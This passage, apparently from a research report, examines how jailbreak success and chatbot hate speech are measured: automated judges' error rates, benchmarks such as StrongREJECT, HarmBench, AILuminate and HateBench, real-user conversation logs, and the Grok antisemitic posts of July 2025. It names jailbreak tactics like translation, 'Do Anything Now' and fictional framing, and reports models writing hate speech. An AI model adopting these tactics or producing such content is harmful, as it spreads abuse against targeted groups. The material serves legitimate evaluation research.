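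Judges are also more reliable on some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than at spotting bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different judges also often disagreed about the same reply. With copyright, a judge that doesn't have the original can't reliably tell a faithful copy from a convincing imitation. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the reply with the original, though they must still decide how close a match must be to count.

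Researchers check other graders against human judgments, but human graders are expensive and need a definition to work from. Chouldechova and colleagues give hate speech as an example of a contested concept, for which a grader's accuracy means little until someone has specified what counts. The instructions given to graders can also change the result. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted a reply as harmful if the model complied, even if the content was wrong or would not work. Souly and colleagues judged a reply by how much it would help the person who asked for it. A half-coherent manifesto would probably count as a success under the first rule but might well fail under the second.

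### StrongREJECT and inflated claims

Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a claim that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4 43% of the time, but the replies they got were mostly empty or incoherent. They concluded that jailbreak researchers often exaggerate their success, partly because each team makes up its own test, and they built StrongREJECT as a shared test.

It has 313 requests in six categories, which include violence and "hate, harassment and discrimination" but not copyright. Leading models refused all of them when asked plainly, and a person with internet access could check the answers. The grader is a language model with a scoring guide. It decides whether the reply is a refusal, then marks how specific and how convincing it is, each from one to five, and rescales those marks to run from zero to one:

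score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response scores zero if it is a refusal, or if it complies but is neither specific nor convincing.

To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate four models' replies to 60 of the requests across 17 jailbreaks. They then compared several automated graders, including one from *HarmBench* (2024), another shared test, with the median human rating for each of 1,361 replies. In the table, a positive bias means that the grader scored jailbreaks higher than the people did, on a scale from zero to one. The last column shows how closely the grader's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the people's ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

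| Grader | Average bias | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 as a simple judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with scoring guide | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Keyword matching scored jailbreaks too high by nearly half the scale and tended to rank worse jailbreaks above better ones. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well. To test this, they tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model retrained not to refuse, so any drop in its score had to come from worse answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to damage Dolphin's answers most, and also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

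The models were still far from safe. When the researchers kept only the most effective jailbreak for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models they tested.

However, usefulness is a better standard for bomb recipes than for abuse, because a recipe with the wrong quantities doesn't work, while a crude, unconvincing tirade against an ethnic group is still hate speech. StrongREJECT corrects a real exaggeration of how well attempts succeed, but its grader may underrate success when the text itself is what's forbidden.

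### Later checks of automated judges

Mu ran six graders on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. On the first, of 400 replies, StrongREJECT agreed with people 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. A newer grader called JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, agreed most often, at 92.3%, but its developers had compiled that set. The second set held 330 replies, none of them outright refusals. People considered only 73 of these successful, so a grader that marked every reply a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The grader from another test, JailbreakBench, was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

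*A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges much less reliable. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models and tested four judges, including HarmBench's. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second study labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT grader had already marked as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. A judge can therefore be about 90% accurate overall and still perform poorly on doubtful replies, which matter most when someone is trying many jailbreaks.

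Repeated attempts make a judge's mistakes a bigger problem, because each harmless reply is another chance to record a false success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless replies will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined a method that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request. On one small model, the method had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

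Careful testers can keep false alarms low. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which explains how FAR.AI ranks models, staff labelled 600 attempts, and a panel of three automated graders agreed with them 89% of the time. The panel wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, but it also missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology, which made models look safer there.

Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect of such errors in a formula:

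reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In one example, two models both write forbidden text half the time, and the grader classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rate is 60% for one model, because the grader more often mistakes acceptable text for forbidden text, and 46% for the other, because it more often misses forbidden text.

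### HarmBench and AILuminate

Shared tests at least hold the requests and the grader constant. *HarmBench* divides its requests into standard requests, requests with background material, requests with images, and requests for copyrighted text. The researchers trained a version of Llama 2 to grade the first three groups. For copyright, they used a program that reduces passages to numerical fingerprints and checks the reply against the protected work. This is sounder because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of style or tone.

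MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, runs a family of tests called AILuminate. The tests cover twelve categories of hazard, with more than 24,000 requests per language. MLCommons keeps half of the requests secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Grades run from "Poor" to "Excellent" and depend mainly on how often a model breaks the test's rules compared with a reference model.

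In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) sent 1,200 plain requests to 39 open-weight models, then sent them again using each of a range of known jailbreak tactics, such as fictional framing or translation. The same grader marked both rounds. The table gives the average share of replies it marked as breaking the rules.

| Category | Plain request | With jailbreaks |
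|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.1% | 36.8% |
| Intellectual property | 11.9% | 34.1% |
| Violent crimes | 24.8% | 44.2% |
| All twelve categories | 20.1% | 39.9% |

MLCommons calls the difference between the two rounds the "Resilience Gap". Overall, the gap is about 20 percentage points. Thirty-five of the 39 models got a lower grade with jailbreaks than without, and none got better than "Good".

The gap is wider for hate than for violent crime partly because the models refused more plain requests for hate, which left more refusals for a jailbreak to undo. A narrow gap can mean that models already break the rules often without a jailbreak. In the sexual content category, the gap was only 6 points, but models broke the rules in 41% of replies to plain requests. The averages also give weak and strong tactics the same weight, although a user can choose whichever works best. Some jailbreaks confuse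 a model into a harmless reply, so adding more of them to the test can make models look safer.

The grader is the weakest part of the test. On 921 labelled examples, it missed 17.1% of the replies that broke the rules and wrongly flagged 29.7% of those that didn't. Goel and colleagues chose it from five candidates. One of the others missed 84.8% and wrongly flagged 1.3%, and another missed 11.4% and wrongly flagged 75.9%. If 20% of replies actually broke the rules, then by the formula above the chosen grader would report 40%, and these two would report 4% and 78%.

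The 39.9% in the table could thus correspond to a true rate of about 20%. But the error rates can't have been the same in both rounds, because a grader that wrongly flags 29.7% of acceptable replies would have flagged more than 20.1% of the replies to plain requests. If the grader raises more false alarms when a request includes a jailbreak, grading errors account for some of the gap between the rounds. MLCommons warns that the error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions.

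The categories also don't fully fit manifestos and copied text. None of the twelve is specifically about manifestos, and the intellectual property grader receives the request and the reply but not the original work.

MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026. That February it published a method for classifying jailbreaks, which MLCommons (2026) says is not a benchmark release. MLCommons recommends checking graders separately on each family of jailbreaks, since an overall figure can hide a grader's weakness on particular families. A newer index from the testing company Artificial Analysis combines four public tests with the company's own test of common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as measuring how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would not score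 well.

### A bare model and a consumer app

All 39 models in the MLCommons test were open-weight, and the results are anonymous, so they are weak evidence of what a user of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would get. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also left out commercial models, partly because companies change or withdraw them without notice, which makes results hard to repeat, and partly because submitting harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Suspensions are a safeguard that a test of the model alone leaves out, and they push researchers towards the models that are easiest to test rather than the ones most people use.

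Suppose a model writes the forbidden text in reply to 40% of jailbreaks, and the consumer app's moderation classifier blocks three-quarters of those replies. Researchers would measure a 40% success rate if they tested the model alone and 10% if they tested the app. The 10% figure is closer to what the public is exposed to, but the 40% figure is the relevant one for a business that builds on the model without adding a classifier.

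Testing a bare model can also make an app look safer than it is, because HarmBench and AILuminate send one message and grade one reply. Cisco (2026) argues that such tests systematically understate the risk from people who keep trying over several messages. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

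## How often do real users try to get such text?

In the two largest public collections of real chatbot conversations, software flags as toxic roughly 5% to 10% of what it checks, and most of that is sexual. It labels only a few conversations in every thousand as hate. OpenAI and Anthropic could measure attempts in their own much larger traffic, but their headline figures are for things like banned accounts and police referrals, which don't show how often users try to get such text.

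### Where the conversations come from

Researchers made both collections by offering people free access to chatbots and keeping what they typed. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice that the researchers could collect and publish their conversations. The researchers collected about 1.04 million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses, with the largest shares in the United States, Russia and China.

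The other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains one million conversations from the researchers' own website, collected between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to any of 25 models or compare two side by side, again for free and without registering. They consented to publication by accepting the terms of use. Almost half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model with little safety training. Only about 17,000 were with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 or Claude 2.

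### How much of the toxic text is hate or violence

Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers over every turn, meaning one message from the user and the chatbot's reply. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of the users' messages as toxic, and an open-source program called Detoxify flagged 8.12%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. At least one flagged 6.58% of the chatbots' replies. The researchers read some of the turns that only one program had flagged and judged most of them toxic, so each program missed many toxic turns that the other flagged.

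OpenAI's classifier labelled 88.51% of the toxic user messages as sexual, which leaves 11.49% for everything else. Because that split comes from OpenAI's classifier alone, it has to be applied to that classifier's own 6.05%:

11.49% × 6.05% ≈ 0.7%

About seven in every thousand user messages were therefore toxic in some other way, a figure that combines hate, harassment, violence and self-harm. Using the 10.46% figure instead would give 1.2%, but only if Detoxify's additional flags divide in the same proportions.

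The calculation is also rough because a message can have several labels, so a violent sexual story may count as sexual and drop out of the remainder. Zhao and colleagues list each category separately too. In that list, violence alone is 0.79%, more than the whole remainder, and sexual content is 5.93%, although 88.51% of 6.05% is only 5.35%. The listed percentages are probably shares of a different total, which the researchers don't specify.

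The same classifier's labels are available for both collections.

| Label | WildChat, share of turns | LMSYS-Chat-1M, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 5.93% | 3.40% |
| Harassment | 0.70% | 2.12% |
| Violence | 0.79% | 0.95% |
| Hate | 0.14% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.09% |

The columns measure different things. WildChat's figure counts turns, while Zheng and colleagues counted a whole conversation as flagged if any message in it was. They flagged 54,427 conversations in all, or 5.4%. WildChat conversations average about 2.5 turns, so if every hateful turn came from a different conversation, roughly 0.36% of conversations would contain one. The match with the LMSYS-Chat-1M figure means little, for two reasons. LMSYS-Chat-1M counts messages from both users and chatbots, which mixes attempts with results. The rate also depends on the classifier. Detoxify puts 0.38% of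 WildChat turns in "identity attack", its closest category to hate, which is nearly three times as many as OpenAI's classifier labelled as hate.

A fair estimate is therefore that these programs detect hate in a few of every thousand conversations in these two collections. The figures for violence are harder to interpret because the label doesn't distinguish a manifesto from a battle scene, and 62% of a sample of English conversations from WildChat began with a request for help with writing. Some of the harassment may be users swearing at the chatbot.

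Neither program checks for copied text, so the collections' toxicity figures don't measure how often users try to get copyright-infringing text. The 20 million ChatGPT logs at issue in copyright litigation against OpenAI are a more promising source for that rate.

### How often people use a jailbreak

Many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts that circulated online. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent, which is under 1% of conversations even if each use was in a separate conversation. "Do Anything Now" had the most users: 531 people tried it 2,337 times. The prompt with the most uses asked for sexual stories, and only 211 people used it 3,903 times, or about 18 times each. Another was named after users of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, and 56 people used it 408 times.

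A few persistent people can thus push up a per-message rate. The 56 people who used the 4chan prompt made up about 0.03% of the addresses in the collection. But a count of seven famous prompts misses anyone who reworded one or wrote their own.

Zhao and colleagues treated a jailbreak as successful if either classifier flagged the reply. By that measure, "Do Anything Now" succeeded 15.83% of the time and the popular sexual prompt 61.82%. The gap doesn't prove that the sexual prompt was better at getting past refusals, since someone might use "Do Anything Now" to ask for a joke, and a harmless answer would count as a failure.

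Zheng and colleagues used an even broader definition. They called a conversation an attempt if the classifier flagged any of the user's messages, and a success if it flagged any of the model's replies, whether or not the user had tried to disguise anything. They also ran a small test in which they took the top five attempts made on each of ten models, sent all 50 to several models, and checked the replies with the same company's classifier. The table shows both kinds of result.

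| Model | Conversations | Attempts, share of conversations | Successes, relative to attempts | Success in the test of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 85% | 66% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 95% | not tested |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 69% | 74% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 30% | 34% |
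| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 23% | 18% |

Models with little safety training wrote flagged text in reply to most attempts, while Llama 2, which had a good deal of it, rarely did. The test of 50 conversations ranks the models in roughly the same order, but Claude 2 and Llama 2 differ by only one reply, or two percentage points. Users got flagged text from GPT-3.5 Turbo more often than the selected jailbreaks did. A laboratory test can therefore underestimate how often users succeed as well as overestimate it, although 175 attempts, most of them probably sexual, are too few to conclude much about hate speech.

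Nearly a quarter of Vicuna-33B's conversations count as attempts, an unusually high share. People looking for sexual stories may have learned that it seldom refused, or a handful of them may have used it constantly. In the collection, Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk.

Zheng and colleagues break down the jailbreak conversations by category, apparently according to the model's replies. They label four conversations with GPT-4 as hate, three with Claude 2 and 16 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is between about 0.05% and 0.2% of all conversations with each model. These counts are so small that one determined user could have changed any of them.

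Creo and colleagues combined six collections, totalling 2.2 million conversations. They called a conversation a successful jailbreak if software scored both the user's text and the chatbot's as toxic, and an unsuccessful one if it scored only the user's text as toxic. By this definition, 36,288 conversations (1.6%) were successful jailbreaks and 73,941 (3.3%) were unsuccessful ones. They ignored the user's intention because it is hard to measure and because, in their view, the harm lies in the text itself.

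That is a defensible way to measure toxic output, but it defines jailbreaks loosely: it counts rudeness and plain requests, and can miss abuse in polite language. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M also supply 89% of the conversations in the six collections, so the 1.6% mostly repeats what those two already show, with a stricter cut-off.

### Which way the biases run

The measured rate depends heavily on how researchers gather conversations. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's classifier over several collections, it flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It flagged 0.53% in Open Assistant, for which volunteers wrote the prompts, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, which holds conversations people chose to share. The highest rate is nearly 40 times the lowest, and none of these collections comes from the ordinary traffic of a consumer app.

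The two large collections probably contain a higher share of such requests than ordinary use does, because access was free and anonymous. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a service that requires registration. Links to their chatbots also spread on Reddit, and Hugging Face's visitors tend to work with computers. The LMSYS website invited people to compare models, and an obvious way to do that is to test which one will produce outrageous text.

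Asking for consent may bias the results in the opposite direction. Someone seriously planning an attack has good reason to avoid a website that asks permission to publish the conversation, so the collections could contain too many pranks and too few of the rare cases that worry the police most.

Classifiers also miss harmful text, particularly hostility in coded terms that an insider would recognise. Zheng and colleagues read samples and found many potentially harmful conversations that OpenAI's classifier had not flagged. They built a test around toxic messages that one version of the classifier had missed. The next version scored 0.36 out of 1 on it, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. The test was hard by design, so the score doesn't measure the classifier's overall accuracy, but it does show that the update had fixed only part of the problem.

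Both collections are also old. All of LMSYS-Chat-1M dates from 2023 and WildChat ends in spring 2024, and chatbots have since gained a much larger and more typical group of users. The overall share of toxic text is probably higher in these collections than in today's consumer apps, given who used these free websites. It is less clear whether the collections also overstate hate speech, because the classifiers may have missed more of it than the extra testers added.

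### What companies disclose about their own traffic

OpenAI has shown it can publish a rate of this kind. In October 2025 it said that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of possible mental health emergencies, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 560,000 people. If the same share asked for racist abuse, that would also be about 560,000 people. OpenAI also runs Signals, which continually measures how people use AI and publishes the results, mainly to inform economic debate, according to OpenAI.

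Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes hate or violent extremism in its headline figures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and for child safety, including 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also gives a separate count for child safety.

Anthropic's best-known enforcement figure is the number of accounts it bans. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. In July 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of that year. Misuse didn't necessarily grow nearly eightfold in six months, because the total also rises when Anthropic gains users or improves its detection, and one person can open many accounts. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where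 Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Some bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more detailed reporting. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the accompanying spreadsheets sort the company's moderation actions by type of violation, method of detection and penalty. The spreadsheets are the closest thing to a public breakdown, but they count actions, and one piece of content can lead to several. Complaints from the public appear under the violation the complainant alleged, even when OpenAI found a different one or none. The report also combines ChatGPT with other services, including a video generator and a developers' forum. OpenAI cautions against comparing the data across services or periods.

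Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude's website that fall under the law, from May to December 2025, and says that the official templates don't always suit such a service. Even a precise count of moderation actions for hate speech wouldn't be enough to calculate how often users attempt it, because that also requires the number of conversations the company checked, and some attempts would never lead to an action.

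Police referrals cover a much narrower set of cases. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the number of users or conversations behind that total, or figures for any earlier quarter. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read flagged conversations in context, and the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. The total should therefore exclude users who ask for a manifesto as a tasteless joke, and it might include people who are planning a murder but never asked for forbidden text.

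Such totals also depend on how much the staff can read. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages in its queue.

Both companies also publish reports on the misuse they have disrupted. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven subjects, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. They include cyberattacks, influence campaigns and fraud, but not hate speech or violent extremism. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* consists of case studies, such as one about an influence operation linked to Chinese law enforcement. Investigators pick these cases because they are serious or instructive, so the reports do not show how common each kind of misuse is.

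Better figures may come from OpenAI, which has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one on the second half of 2026. The reports are to include data on violence and on how well the company's safeguards work, but as Rijo notes, OpenAI hasn't said which measures it will publish. The public would learn more from the share of conversations in which users sought extremist propaganda, and the share of those in which ChatGPT wrote it, than from another total of bans or referrals.

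### Why people try

Conversation logs record what people asked for but seldom why. The best count of motives comes from *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which studied 609 conversations with Luda, a South Korean companion chatbot with the persona of a female college student. Luda became popular in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. Its users posted screenshots of their conversations on a Korean forum similar to Reddit, and three Korean speakers labelled the purpose of each conversation for an earlier study.

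| User's apparent purpose | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation, no test | 300 | 49% |
| Testing the technology | 109 | 18% |
| Raising social issues to see the reaction | 70 | 11% |
| Playing a dating game or "taming" the chatbot | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Trying to extract private information | 20 | 3% |

Half of these users weren't testing Luda. Choi and colleagues also describe the hate speech category in terms of sexual desires and sexual harassment, so it is less relevant than its name suggests. Attempts to get Luda to share a hateful opinion could fall under social issues instead. The two categories together contain 121 conversations, or 20%, which is a generous upper limit for attempts at abuse that providers forbid.

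That share can't be applied to ChatGPT, because people who post screenshots on a fan forum choose ones that will amuse or shock other fans, and they talk to a companion differently from how they talk to an assistant. The labellers also agreed only moderately about users' purposes. When Choi and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4, its labels matched the human ones only 38% of the time, and it often mistook casual conversation for a test. A company that used software to classify its users' motives could easily make the same mistake on a far larger scale.

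The copied prompts in WildChat also suggest curiosity and entertainment, which were common motives in the survey of chatbot users mentioned earlier. People tried "Do Anything Now" about four times each on average, which looks like experimenting. The far heavier use of the sexual prompt looks like a regular pastime.

Creo and colleagues read a sample of conversations from ShareGPT and from two public contests at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, in which participants tried to make models misbehave. Most of the conversations weren't jailbreak attempts. People were asking general knowledge questions or finding out what the system could do, perhaps before trying something worse.

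Malice is the hardest motive to count, because someone who wants racist abuse to post can type the same words as someone testing whether the chatbot will refuse. OpenAI's reviewers therefore look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, but even with a long record, the user's intent can be disputed. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. Over two months, he had allegedly discussed with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

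## How readily do deployed chatbots write hate speech?

How readily a chatbot writes hate speech depends mainly on the model. In a 2026 test, three OpenAI models wrote no hate speech in 5,508 replies, even when researchers added jailbreaks that had worked on earlier chatbots. A small model that anyone can download wrote it in about two-thirds of its replies to the same requests. Far-right users have still got propaganda out of commercial chatbots. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X shortly after its maker changed its instructions.

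### What far-right users do

In *Say it's only fictional*, Molas and Lopes (2024) studied what far-right users tell one another about AI. Working for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a Dutch think tank, they followed dozens of groups and threads on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit. They searched for mentions of AI and collected more than 100 posts from late 2023 to summer 2024, along with 7,082 replies, 5,552 photos and 816 videos. They sorted it all by hand and kept 337 relevant messages, comments and images.

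The researchers found that users often helped each other. When someone asked which program to use or how to get round a restriction, others named a tool, tried out wording or offered advice in private. Banned users explained what had triggered the ban and where they had gone next. Some people made their content with a less restrictive tool, then returned to a mainstream platform to post it.

A few people offered to pay for content or charged for it, at prices from $2 a post to $25 for five minutes' work. Molas and Lopes calculate that someone could earn $2,400 a day this way, but that assumes eight hours of nonstop work at the top rate, and they don't report anyone earning that much.

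Much of the collection concerns pictures and songs. Users who wanted text tended to disguise its purpose. One group tried milder wording until a tool produced racist jokes. Others asked ChatGPT to describe Nazi Germany from the viewpoint of citizens who had prospered under it, and got a flattering account of the regime. Another user asked how a hypothetical person might become a Nazi and then recover. Molas and Lopes count this as misuse because the details could help someone groom recruits, but a novelist or a youth worker could have asked the same question.

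Safeguards did hinder these users, who complained about refusals, bans and tricks that had stopped working. Molas and Lopes conclude that language models in particular became more resistant over the period. Most of the complaints they quote seem to be about image generators, so the evidence for text is thinner.

Molas and Lopes recommend less testing and more monitoring of real users, because laboratory tests miss tactics that people are using. That criticism is fair for many tests, but this kind of monitoring can't produce a success rate, because the researchers chose posts for their relevance and couldn't see the attempts that nobody mentioned.

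### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. According to PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt that weekend. The new version included instructions to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

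Grok then made antisemitic posts, repeating the old claim that Jews run Hollywood and appearing to praise Hitler, according to a news report carried by Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. The company began taking the posts down, and on 9 July Musk replaced the model with the newer Grok 4. Good Morning America's *AI chatbots are creating more hateful online content* (2025) reported that X later said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" and had been able to update the model quickly where its training could be better.

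The timing makes the new instructions the most likely cause, but not a certain one, because xAI had announced other improvements that week and X's statement mentioned training.

Here the operator's own instructions, rather than a user's jailbreak, seem to have pushed the model towards hate speech. Training a model to prioritise its operator over its users doesn't prevent this, and because xAI was both maker and operator, no one had higher authority over the model. A new system prompt also changes every conversation at once, whereas a successful jailbreak changes only one, so hate speech can become more common even if no more people seek it.

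Small operators can do something similar. OpenAI lets customers build their own versions of ChatGPT with standing instructions and offer them in a public store. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found some that seemed to exist for writing hate speech. One, called "Hate", wrote a hateful post when a user asked for something to put on Facebook.

### What models write when researchers ask

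HateBench mainly tests software that detects hate speech, but the researchers first needed hate speech written by language models. The lead researcher, Xinyue Shen, had also led the earlier study of "Do Anything Now" prompts. Her team listed 34 groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion, national origin, gender, sexuality and disability. For each group they used six requests that earlier researchers had tried on ChatGPT, three for negative text and three for positive or neutral text. They sent every request to six models, without a jailbreak and with each of two known jailbreaks, and repeated each version three times, which gave 11,016 replies. Two people labelled each reply, and a third decided when they disagreed.

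The models wrote hate speech in 340 of 3,672 replies to plain requests (9%) and in 3,301 of 7,344 replies to jailbreaks (45%). Half the requests didn't ask for anything negative, so the rate could have been as high as 19% for the plain requests that did.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added three newer models. The table shows the share of each model's 1,836 replies that contained hate speech, with plain requests and jailbreaks combined.

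| Model | HateBench (2025) | Repeat (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 38% | 48% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 37% | 48% |
| Dolly 2 7B | 30% | 47% |
| OPT 6.7B | 17% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 68% |
| gpt-oss-20b | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0% |

Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are commercial models that OpenAI could have changed between the experiments. Both jailbreaks had stopped working on GPT-4, and one had stopped working on GPT-3.5.

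The other four original models can be downloaded, and Becker and colleagues used the same versions as the earlier study. The models hadn't changed, so the higher figures must come from chance or from differences in how the two teams ran them and labelled the replies. Labelling is a likely cause. Becker and colleagues couldn't have people read every reply, so they used another model, GPT-5-mini, to label them. When they checked 100 of OPT's replies by hand, their labels differed from GPT-5-mini's on 36, mostly because it had labelled harmless text as hateful. The labels matched on all 200 replies they checked from gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5-nano, so the zeros are more trustworthy than the increases.

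Even so, a zero here shows only that a model resisted plain requests and two old jailbreaks. A new jailbreak might work better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes models that do well on ordinary safety tests but are weaker against deliberate attacks. The repeat didn't include Claude, Gemini or Grok, and its newer OpenAI models are small.

In the original figures, people labelled 1,079 of GPT-3.5's replies as hate speech, but only 918 of its replies answered a request for negative text. At least 161 of the replies labelled as hate speech must therefore have answered requests for positive or neutral text. The jailbreak evidently both removed refusals and made the model abusive when nobody had asked for abuse. This fits the evidence from Lu and colleagues that the character a user assigns to a model affects what it writes as well as whether it refuses.

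#### A campaign group's test

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, ran a smaller test of 17 downloadable models. For ADL's *The Safety Divide*, researchers sent ten requests to each model, repeating each request ten times. Some requests were for hateful text, such as a persuasive case that the Holocaust never happened, and others were for dangerous information, such as how to make explosives.

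The models produced harmful text 14% of the time when asked for Holocaust denial, and none refused a request based on an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The highest rates of harmful replies were for requests for information, at 68% for untraceable guns and silencers and 44% for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops. ADL's overall scores combine these requests with the hate speech ones, so they are a poor measure of hate speech alone.

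ADL calculated those scores from three rates. "Evasion" means giving harmful material behind a disclaimer, and the two weights, a and b, varied with the request:

score = a × refusal rate + b × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − a − b) × (1 − harmful rate)

Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest among the models ADL ranked, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, with 57. Under this formula, a model that refuses everything scores 100. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99 because it refused almost every request, and ADL left it out of most of the results for that reason.

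The method for finding harmful replies is a bigger weakness. ADL used a program that looked for words such as "kill", "racist" and "discriminate", so a reply explaining why a claim is racist could count as harmful. This may explain why GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o in ADL's comparison with two commercial models. GPT-4o refused 82% of requests and gave no harmful replies, while GPT-5 refused 69% and gave harmful replies 26% of the time. ADL notes that GPT-5 is designed to give partial or general answers where an older model would refuse, and that it often addresses a stereotype within its answer.

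ADL says people reviewed some of the replies, but acknowledges that the program may have misclassified others. It calls the study exploratory and says it used few requests and didn't report the models' settings.

### Target, language and style

**Target group.** Becker and colleagues found hate speech in about 38% to 53% of the replies that weren't refusals, depending on the target. The share was highest for religious groups and lowest for disability and sexuality. Shen's team had also found more hate speech about religion.

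These differences are fairly small, and some of the apparent variation between targets could come from the judge's errors, because it was not equally accurate for every group. Becker and colleagues measured its accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a grader misses hate speech or flags harmless text. On the original HateBench replies, the judge scored 0.96 for text about Christians but only 0.75 for text about Asian people.

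Whether a request names a group at all probably matters more. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that 52,002 ordinary requests produced almost no abuse. The replies averaged 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean that text is more likely to be toxic, and only 13 scored above 0.5. When the researchers asked for insults in various literary styles, ChatGPT readily wrote them, and they averaged 0.478. It refused when the request also specified a nationality, a gender or another identifiable group.

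This roughly matches makers' rules, which generally allow rudeness and forbid abuse of groups. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a user could take a general insult and add the group by hand.

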